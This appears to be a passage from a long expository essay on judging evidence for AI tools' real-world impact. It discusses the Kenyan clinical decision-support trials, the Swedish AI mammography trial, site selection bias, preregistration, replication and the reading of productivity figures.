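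Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is a relative reduction of 12%, almost the same as for treatment errors, but the number needed to treat is 200 instead of 14. The difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and say that the study was too small to detect such a difference. They conclude that the tool can "meaningfully reduce diagnostic and treatment errors" and that larger studies should examine patient outcomes.

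### The second study

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes, run from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the research, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

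The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither group knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

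Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, or about 1.5 more failures per thousand with the tool. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Using the same statistical model, the researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per thousand patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

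The raw rates pool all the clinics, while the adjusted ratio allows for differences between clinics and between officers. The two can point in opposite directions if the officers with the tool saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. An invented example with two clinics has this pattern:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with the tool | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |
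| Failures without the tool | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool did better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

In the Kenyan trial, the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. In the first study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, which largely prevents this problem. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, so the uneven spread is only the most likely explanation. A few officers may also have had unusually many failures for reasons unrelated to the tool. The raw total counts each of those failures in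 full, while the model attributes some of them to the officer.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate for this design, but it depends heavily on the model because there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each on average. The researchers report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

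Either figure alone would have misled readers. They might have concluded from the raw rates that the tool did slight harm. If Penda had published only the odds ratio, it could have advertised 23% lower odds of treatment failure without disclosing that more patients in the AI group had a failure, or that the interval was consistent with no effect.

### Better notes and partly followed advice

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated them higher when the officer had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). If 80% of notes had an appropriate diagnosis without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that only 87% did with it.

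Notes were better with the tool, but prescribing was not clearly better. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, the physicians judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct for 42% of the 145 patients with the tool and 46% of the 170 without it. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run. That comparison excludes the cost of developing and maintaining the tool.

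Part of the reason may be that officers often did not follow the advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 91.8% of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A better model would not necessarily change how officers respond to the advice. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas the first study provided coaching.

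### Reading the two studies together

The two studies are consistent. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or 2.6 fewer failures per thousand patients. That is well inside the trial's range of 13 fewer to 1 more. The real effect would probably be smaller, since many patients get worse despite correct treatment.

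Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, for which 9,000 patients are enough. Detecting a 13% relative fall from the same baseline would take well over 100,000. Halving treatment failure was an ambitious target for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by about an eighth, although the researchers registered their plan before the first study's results came out.

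The second study began four days after the first one ended, so some of its control officers had probably just spent eleven weeks with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without the tool. If the control officers kept those habits, the second study would underestimate the benefit of introducing the tool to officers who had never used it.

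Fourteen days is also too short to observe most of the benefit of catching high blood pressure or diabetes. Both studies also have a form of site selection bias, because they took place in one private, urban network that already audited its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. But it might help less in other clinics, because Penda had years of experience with electronic records and built the tool around its own routines.

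Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that "any benefit, if present, is probably modest". They also say there is strong evidence that it improved the quality of care, but this evidence comes from ratings of notes. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. They add that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Six patients died during the study, and the reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool.

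### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening took place at four sites in south-west Sweden, where women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each one from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

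*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found and how many readings they did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts of interval cancers and false alarms below are calculated from the published rates and totals.

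| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Relative change | Absolute change per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% more | 1.4 more |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1% more | 0.1 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 12% fewer | 0.21 fewer |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer | 920 fewer |

The fall in workload is the clearest result because it is large in both relative and absolute terms. However, workload here means the number of readings, which does not account for how long each one took. The rise in cancers detected is also clear (the interval for the ratio is 1.09 to 1.51) and amounts to about one extra cancer detected per 700 women screened.

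It is harder to say whether those extra cancers were worth finding. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning the cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never cause harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. But overdiagnosis would also produce small cancers that have not spread. It is more reassuring that about half of the extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade.

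Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. A programme can therefore raise its sensitivity by finding more cancers at screening, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. In this trial, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. The radiologists may have found them a round early, or some might never have needed treatment. Comparing the two groups at the next round would help to settle this, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

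### What non-inferiority means

The primary outcome of the Swedish trial was the interval cancer rate, and the researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose in advance the largest worsening they would accept, called the margin, and check whether the data rule out anything worse. They don't need to show that the new method is better, as they would in an ordinary trial. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case a much lower workload.

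The margin was a 20% relative increase. Without AI, there were 1.76 interval cancers per thousand women, so the researchers would accept an increase to about 2.11. The rate with AI was 1.55, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its target because 1.18 is below 1.20, but it would have missed a 15% margin.

The result suggests that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise the interval cancer rate by a fifth or more. It doesn't establish that the AI lowered the rate, because the confidence interval also includes no change and an increase of up to 18%. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 per thousand women screened, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Even if the estimate is exactly right, radiologists would have to screen about 4,800 women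 with AI to avoid one interval cancer.

ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline, along with 27% fewer aggressive cancers. The second figure is based on 43 cases against 59, or about 0.3 fewer per thousand women, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than one time in ten. Gommers and colleagues label this comparison descriptive. Independent experts have also read the 12% as an improvement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the reduction clinically relevant but notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country.

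Gommers and colleagues interpret the results more cautiously, but still favourably. They write of "consistently favourable outcomes" and say that screening programmes may consider introducing the AI. According to AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results potentially justify using it to ease the pressure on radiologists. This is the best-supported reason to use the AI, because it depends only on the fall in workload and the assurance that screening did not get much worse.

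The result also applies to version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. If those figures carry over, the newer version would send two readers more of the cancers that radiologists can already find, but no more of those they miss.

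### Proxy outcomes and patient outcomes

Neither programme measured deaths from breast cancer, which screening exists to prevent. Interval cancers are a fairly good proxy for those deaths because they tend to be more aggressive and have a worse prognosis. The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker proxy, since it can rise through overdiagnosis. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that the trial was the first time AI had improved "the outcomes of patients with breast cancer", but the researchers did not measure whether women lived longer or needed less treatment.

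The ratings of notes in Kenya have a different weakness, because the tool can improve the notes without improving the care. The physicians saw only the clinicians' notes, and by the end of the first study clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note may earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same treatment. The physicians in that study also found fewer wrong medicines when clinicians had the tool, so it seems unlikely that only the notes improved.

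This weakness may matter more when an AI does the rating. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same kind of notes. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who get feedback from a language model all day may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

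Patient reports can also mislead. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a prescription, whether or not they need it. Judged by how many patients seek care elsewhere, a tool that stopped needless antibiotics could appear to harm patients. Reporting both a proxy and a patient outcome, as both Kenyan papers do, at least lets readers notice when the two conflict.

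Measuring deaths and hospital stays avoids most of these problems, but these events are rare. In the second Kenyan study, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. At the original pace of recruitment, a trial of that size would have lasted about two and a half years. The Swedish researchers enrolled more than 100,000 women in 20 months because they worked within a national screening programme that was already inviting women.

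## Field experiments and pilots in development economics

The Swedish researchers tested their AI system inside a running screening programme, so any wider use would take place in much the same clinics. Development economists, who study how to improve incomes, health and schooling in poorer countries, can seldom test a programme under the conditions in which it would be widely used. Typically a charity runs a programme in a few districts, researchers randomly assign villages or schools to take part, and a government then decides whether to offer it to millions of people. The effect of a teaching programme depends on who teaches, who supervises and what the pupils already know, so economists have worried much more than drug researchers about whether a pilot's result will hold elsewhere. The same concern applies to most AI products, which are more like a teaching programme than a pill that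 contains the same drug everywhere.

Pilots also tend to happen in unusual places. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, points out that a randomised trial needs a capable local partner, and that organisations that already know their programme works are more willing to let outsiders measure it. He found that about 2% of the 1,903 microfinance institutions (which make small loans to poor borrowers) in a global database had taken part in randomised trials. These were older and larger than the rest and had lower costs per borrower. Site selection can also lead a pilot to understate a programme's effect elsewhere, because an innovative partner may already run so many good programmes that one more adds little.

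### One energy programme at 111 sites

Measuring site selection bias takes many trials of the same programme, which hardly anyone can afford. Allcott found such a set of trials in the United States, outside development economics. A company called Opower worked with electricity suppliers to post customers a two-page letter that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and gave tips on saving. By February 2013, 58 suppliers had started 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the country. The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of recipients cancelled them in the first year, so differences between results probably came from the places and the customers.

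At the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% in the first year. Ten large randomised trials spread across a country would count as excellent evidence in most fields. Allcott used the household data from these sites to predict the average effect at the next 101 in two ways. One method assumed that the effect varies linearly with characteristics such as house size. The other gave more weight to households that resembled those at the later sites.

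The true average saving at the later sites was 1.26%. The two forecasts overstated it by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about a half and a third. In a national programme, the error would amount to between $560 million and $920 million of electricity in the first year.

Adjusting for household characteristics did not improve the forecast. Homes with electric heating save about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites but only 12% at the first ten. The straight-line method therefore raised its forecast by about 0.24 points, although the true average was lower. Predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated across individual sites.

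Allcott then looked for reasons in all 111 trials. On average, sites that started a year later saved 0.17 points less. Part of the decline happened within suppliers. Many sent the letters first to heavy users, who have more to cut, and later to lighter users. Each new group of customers saved about 0.09 points less than the same supplier's previous group.

Suppliers in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Non-profit suppliers were willing to try an unproven product, while companies with private investors tended to wait for the first results or for legal targets on saving energy. When those companies did join, their customers saved less, perhaps because customers pay less attention to what such companies send them. Large suppliers, by contrast, were more likely to sign up even though they often serve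 cities, where people may not know their neighbours and seem to care less about the comparison.

Very little of this was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to win the first ten and went ahead with whoever agreed. The supplier characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in the program's effect between earlier and later suppliers, so a forecast that accounted for wealth, politics, size and ownership would still have been too high. An AI company that sells first to its most enthusiastic customers and quotes their results can expect the same bias, even if it reports them all honestly.

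### The assumption behind every forecast

A forecast from pilot sites to other sites depends on an assumption that economists call external unconfoundedness. In plain words, once the analyst has allowed for known differences between the people in the two sets of sites, knowing that a site was in the pilot gives no clue to how well the programme works there. For a large number of sites, Allcott writes it as

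E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

Here τₛ(x) is the average effect at site *s* on people with characteristics *x*, Dₛ is 1 for pilot sites and 0 for the sites the forecast concerns, and E is the average over sites.

A firm that tries an AI tool in its Leeds office and then buys it for Madrid has to assume that the effect is the same in both. With many sites, the assumption is much easier to believe, because the effects may differ as long as the differences average out. They will if the sites are picked at random, but not necessarily if the sites volunteer. Allcott compared forecasts of the average effect over all 111 sites from random samples of sites with forecasts from the sites in the order they joined. The error shrank quickly as the random samples grew. Forecasts from the sites in joining order were not nearly as accurate until only 10 to 30 sites were left to join.

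Choosing sites at random is expensive, and partners can refuse. When researchers evaluated a US job training programme, they approached 200 centres, and 16 agreed. Allcott also suggests putting extra effort into recruiting reluctant partners, and publishing a comparison of the pilot sites with the places where the programme might go next. This comparison can reveal a bias but not remove it. He warns against giving up randomisation within sites to save money. In the Opower data, trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than before-and-after comparisons at the site itself.

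### Two tests of scaling up

A result can shrink for reasons other than the choice of sites. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. It compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from "nudge units" that governments had set up to test such changes. The 126 included every trial that two of the largest US units had run. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points (33.4% over the control group) in the journals and by 1.4 points (8.0%) in the nudge units.

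DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the nudge effects reported in journals and those found by government nudge units, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. They attribute most of the rest to differences in the kind of nudge, so the gap is not mainly a sign that nudges weaken when governments use them widely. Small trials produce erratic results, and if journals mainly publish the large effects, the published average will be far too high. AI vendors filter the case studies on their websites in a similar way. The comparison with the nudge units was possible because someone had kept a record of every trial, including those with disappointing results.

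*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) compared hiring contract teachers through the charity World Vision with hiring them through the government. Contract teachers work on fixed terms for less pay than civil servants, and earlier trials in several countries had found that they raise test scores cheaply. The study randomly divided 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group received a contract teacher through World Vision, each school in the second received one through the government on an identical contract, and schools in the third received none.

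The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The government's teachers had no detectable effect. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap.

Part of the explanation was political. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues think teachers in the government group then stopped believing their jobs depended on their performance. Schools in that group also received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay, but only the pay delays were associated with weaker test results. The researchers call these explanations tentative. The comparison between the charity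 and the government is much firmer because it rests on random assignment.

The trial also tested different versions of the contract. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools that combined higher pay with training for parents' committees to oversee the teacher, though few schools had that combination. The government launched the national programme before the trial's results were available and did not adopt the combination. Bold and colleagues add that governments can take over a charity's programme successfully, as they have done with mass treatment for parasitic worms. For AI tools, the equivalent question is whether the buyer will supply the same support as the pilot team did, such as the coaching that accompanied AI Consult in its first study.

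### Registries and analysis plans

Economists register trials much as medical researchers do, mainly on the American Economic Association's registry. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, counted a little under 1,000 new registrations in 2019 and around 1,650 in 2024 across that registry and a smaller one for development studies.

Registration has not led to full reporting. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 317 studies that researchers had registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, results were publicly available for 42% of the studies' 5,057 hypotheses. Of these results, 64% were null, meaning that the researchers found no significant effect, and there was little sign that null results were more likely to go missing. In medicine, by contrast, Turner and colleagues had found that nearly all the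 missing antidepressant trials were unfavourable.

The 42% figure needs careful interpretation because the average study registered 16 hypotheses. A team that published its three main results and forgot the other thirteen would lower the figure considerably without hiding anything important, but readers cannot distinguish that team from one that dropped thirteen awkward results. The researchers also tested ways to recover missing results. Contacting study teams directly raised the share of hypotheses with results by 6.2 percentage points, while only making them aware of the problem had no significant effect. After so many years, much of the missing evidence probably cannot be recovered.

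A registry entry can be a few lines long. A pre-analysis plan goes further and fixes the outcomes, groups and statistical methods before the data arrive. Olken explains the need for one in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*. If a programme has no effect and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so researchers who can choose what to report will usually have a significant result to report. Olken cites an experiment whose data would have let researchers with opposite agendas reach contradictory conclusions, each coherent and based on real, significant results.

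Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from the randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one turns out significant, which tends to leave a suspicious cluster of results just over the significance threshold. Registered studies looked no different from unregistered ones, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

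Brodeur and colleagues conclude that a pre-analysis plan matters and registration alone does not. Many registered studies had no plan, or one too vague to restrict what the researchers did later. The evidence is observational, so the difference may arise because more careful researchers write complete plans. Economists also don't fully agree on what a plan should contain, and Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) observe in *In Praise of Moderation* that the definition remains unclear even as plans become more common. Still, the result is a warning for AI companies and regulators who might copy the registry without requiring detailed plans.

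Journals can still reject a dull result from a study that was registered and had a plan. With a "registered report", editors review the design and agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. The Journal of Development Economics began offering these in 2018, and Replication Research, a journal for repeat studies, also invites them on its *Submissions* page. A company could make a similar commitment by publishing a pilot's design along with the date on which it will release the results.

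### What happened when others checked the results

Economics journals increasingly require authors to share their data and code, which lets outsiders repeat the calculations. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (April 2026) describes the largest check so far on the social sciences as a whole. In this project, called SCORE, 865 researchers tested claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in economics, psychology, education and other fields.

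| Test | What the checkers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same analysis on the same data | 143 | 74% matched at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness | Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion, and 34% found nearly the same effect size |
| Replication | Same question with new data | 164 | 49% found a significant effect in the same direction |

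Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the team examined. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of results matched at least approximately, compared with 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of the failures with rebuilt datasets may come from wrong guesses about how the authors had prepared the data, not from errors in the papers. Either way, a buyer who tries to check an AI vendor's figure without the original data and code may be unable to reproduce it.

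The average effect in the replications was 0.10 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.25 in the original papers. The 49% success rate is harder to interpret. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated the methods SCORE used to judge success and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Pooling each original with its replication and correcting for bias gave an effect distinguishable from zero in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. The pooled effects were much closer in size to the replications than to the originals. Many of the original findings were therefore probably real but overstated, as in the antidepressant trials.

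Language models have since made this kind of checking far easier. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the shared data and code behind 4,452 articles in the five top economics journals. For 3,460 of the articles (78%), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix. A discrepancy may be a small mismatch in a minor table, so this is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. A more worrying result came from a test on 1,908 of the articles, in which the model removed one unit of data at a time, such as a single person or place. In 963 of them, removing one unit could change a reported estimate by more than 100%.

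Three researchers used software to rerun economists' analyses, whereas SCORE needed hundreds of people for this kind of work. This was possible because journals had already required authors to share their files. AI companies' models can now audit economists' work, but the companies seldom publish the data behind their own impact figures. Without that data, the same software could not rerun the companies' analyses.

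### The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook

Charities and governments in poorer countries now use chatbots to tutor pupils, advise farmers and answer pregnant women's questions. The *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, notes that few studies of such programmes have been completed so far. One reason is that engineers use "evaluation" to mean testing whether the model answers correctly, while economists use it to mean measuring whether anyone is better off.

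Thirty experts from computer science, economics, psychology and other fields debated a draft of the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) in London in December 2025. According to the Center's *The London Convening*, they wanted a minimum standard because many organisations cannot afford the most advanced methods. The resulting playbook has four levels, each with a "minimum viable evaluation".

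| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three scoring criteria, including one for safety; pass marks set in advance; a test set of 30 to 50 typical exchanges; expert review of the answers |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Automatic records of use; the share who try it and the share who return; a randomised test of improvements |
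| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One important change in knowledge or behaviour; one early sign of harm; records of use combined with a short survey; a check against something outside the app |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, learning or income? | A comparison group large enough to measure the main outcomes, including for subgroups; one frozen version of the product or a small number of versions; cost data |

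Only the fourth level produces a deployment impact claim as defined here, and its minimum requirements are quite demanding. Evaluators must say what the comparison group gets, which might be a human teacher, a simple scripted chatbot or a paper leaflet. They must also tag each version of the product, so that every result can be matched to a version, and keep a hold-out group of randomly chosen people who go without the product while others use it. Where the tool might spread by word of mouth, the Playbook advises assigning whole schools or villages instead of individuals. It also recommends involving independent evaluators, but this is an ideal and not part of the minimum.

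The charity Digital Green runs FarmerChat, an advice service, for about 1.6 million farmers, but the service has not reached level 4. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a Center for Global Development paper by Digital Green's chief executive and a researcher from the think tank, reports that a shorter registration process improved sign-up completion by 21%, and that queries rose by 31% in a partnership that made the data free. It gives no baseline for either figure. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice, but the survey did not compare them with farmers who got advice elsewhere, and people who had stopped using the app may not have answered. The two writers say that such reports cannot replace a randomised trial, and Digital Green is now running trials with outside researchers.

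### When to run the trial

The Playbook grew out of *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (2025), in which Abrol, Chia and colleagues advise funders not to demand impact evaluations too early. They recommend that a team first make the model reliable, then test the product until people use it, then check for changes in behaviour, and only then measure outcomes.

IDinsight, a research organisation that later helped to publish the Playbook, replied to that framework in *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*. Like the framework, the reply recommends waiting until the product works and is stable before measuring its impact. But the framework puts the impact evaluation after the long series of product tests, while IDinsight would run it before them, use the result as a baseline, and repeat the evaluation when enough has changed.

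IDinsight's order seems better for a product that many people already use. A team can spend a year steadily increasing how often pupils use a tutoring app that teaches them nothing. An early test that found no effect would have saved that year. The case for waiting is that adoption takes time. In the first study of AI Consult, the tool had a much smaller effect in the month before the coaching began than in the two months after.

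### Whether a trial is out of date when it appears

The most common objection to trials of AI is that the product has changed by the time the results come out. IDinsight accepts that the tested version may be obsolete by then and that a trial of every version usually costs too much, but notes that some trials are fast and cheap. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, sees the technology's rapid change and its spread as separate obstacles to drawing lasting lessons from a trial.

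The objection applies most to the size of an effect. If a trial finds that pupils with a 2024 tutor gained 5 points, nobody should quote 5 points for the 2026 version. It applies less when something other than the model limited the result, as with AI Consult, whose sound advice clinicians often ignored. A result can also go out of date without any change to the product. Opower's letters stayed much the same for years, but their average effect fell by about a quarter between the first ten sites and the later ones.

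The comparison group can also go out of date. A trial in 2023 could compare pupils who had an AI tutor with pupils who had no chatbot. If most pupils now have a free chatbot on their phones, the useful question is whether the tutor works better than that chatbot. The 2023 trial cannot show this, even if the tutor has not changed.

IDinsight proposes building on the first trial with A/B tests, which randomly give users either the current version or a new one. Suppose a trial finds that an AI tutor raises scores by 5 points over ordinary lessons, and three later A/B tests each find that a new version adds 1 point. Adding these gains gives 8 points, which may well be too high. The team keeps the versions that happened to do best, so part of each gain is luck. Ordinary lessons may also have improved since the trial, and pupils may have tired of the tutor. IDinsight acknowledges that adding gains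 in this way requires strong assumptions, which become harder to defend as the original trial gets older.

A hold-out group of pupils who never get the tutor provides a direct check. If pupils with the latest version score 6 points more than this group, the summed gain of 8 points was 2 points too high. The drawback is that some pupils must go without a product that seems to work, and some of them will find another one for themselves. Without a hold-out group, the team can ask IDinsight's three questions: whether the users or the alternatives have changed, whether the product has changed considerably, and whether people now use it differently. If the answer to any of them is yes, the team has a reason to run a new trial.

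### An AI tutor and "years of schooling"

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank working paper, reports on the Bank's 2024 trial of an AI tutor in Nigeria. Pupils in the first year of senior secondary school spent six weeks in after-school English sessions using Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than pupils randomly assigned not to attend. The paper equates this gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling.

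Researchers convert a test result into years of schooling by dividing the effect by pupils' normal yearly gain, both in standard deviations. The claim that an effect of 0.31 equals 1.5 to 2 years therefore implies a normal gain of about 0.16 to 0.21 a year. But the test behind the 0.31 covered knowledge of AI and digital skills as well as English. Pupils who have just spent six weeks with a chatbot should do well on questions about chatbots, and an ordinary school year teaches little about them. The effect on English, the main outcome, was 0.23, or 1.1 to 1.5 years assuming the same yearly gain.

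The number of years also depends heavily on how much pupils normally learn in a year. Where schools teach little, that yearly gain is small, and dividing by it makes a programme's effect look large. If pupils gained 0.4 standard deviations in an ordinary year, the same 0.23 would be worth about seven months of schooling instead of more than a year. The conversion has the same weakness as a relative reduction reported without its baseline, and the remedy is to print the yearly gain next to the number of years.

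A test on the material of a six-week course also differs from a test of everything pupils learn in a year. The researchers tested pupils at the end of the programme, so the result doesn't establish how much they remembered a year later, although "two years of schooling" suggests a lasting gain. Pupils in the sessions had extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, and the others did not. The trial therefore compared the whole after-school programme with no programme, and an ordinary English club might have produced part of the gain.

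Even so, the effect of 0.23 standard deviations in six weeks is larger than the 0.18 that the charity's contract teachers achieved in Kenya in a trial lasting more than a year, although the two trials used different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile in English.

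## Experiments and surveys on AI at work

Employers mostly buy AI tools to save staff time. Published estimates of the effect range from saving well over half the time a task takes to making the work slower. Much of this variation comes from how each study measured time, what it compared the AI with and which tasks it included. Researchers have studied programmers more than any other workers, partly because software companies keep detailed records of programmers' work.

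### One coding task and three companies

The best-known early figure comes from a 2023 experiment on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Researchers at GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a common programming language, and gave a randomly chosen group of them Copilot. That group took 55.8% less time than the rest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most software work is very different from this exercise, and that the model had probably been trained on many similar programs. The developers could also see the automatic tests their program had to pass. The 55.8% therefore describes a case favourable to Copilot.

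Later writers have also changed the meaning of the number. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites the 55.8% reduction in time per task as a 55.8% increase in productivity. If the time per task falls by a share *t*, output per hour rises by *t* / (1 − *t*), so a developer who needs 55.8% less time can do 126% more such tasks in an hour.

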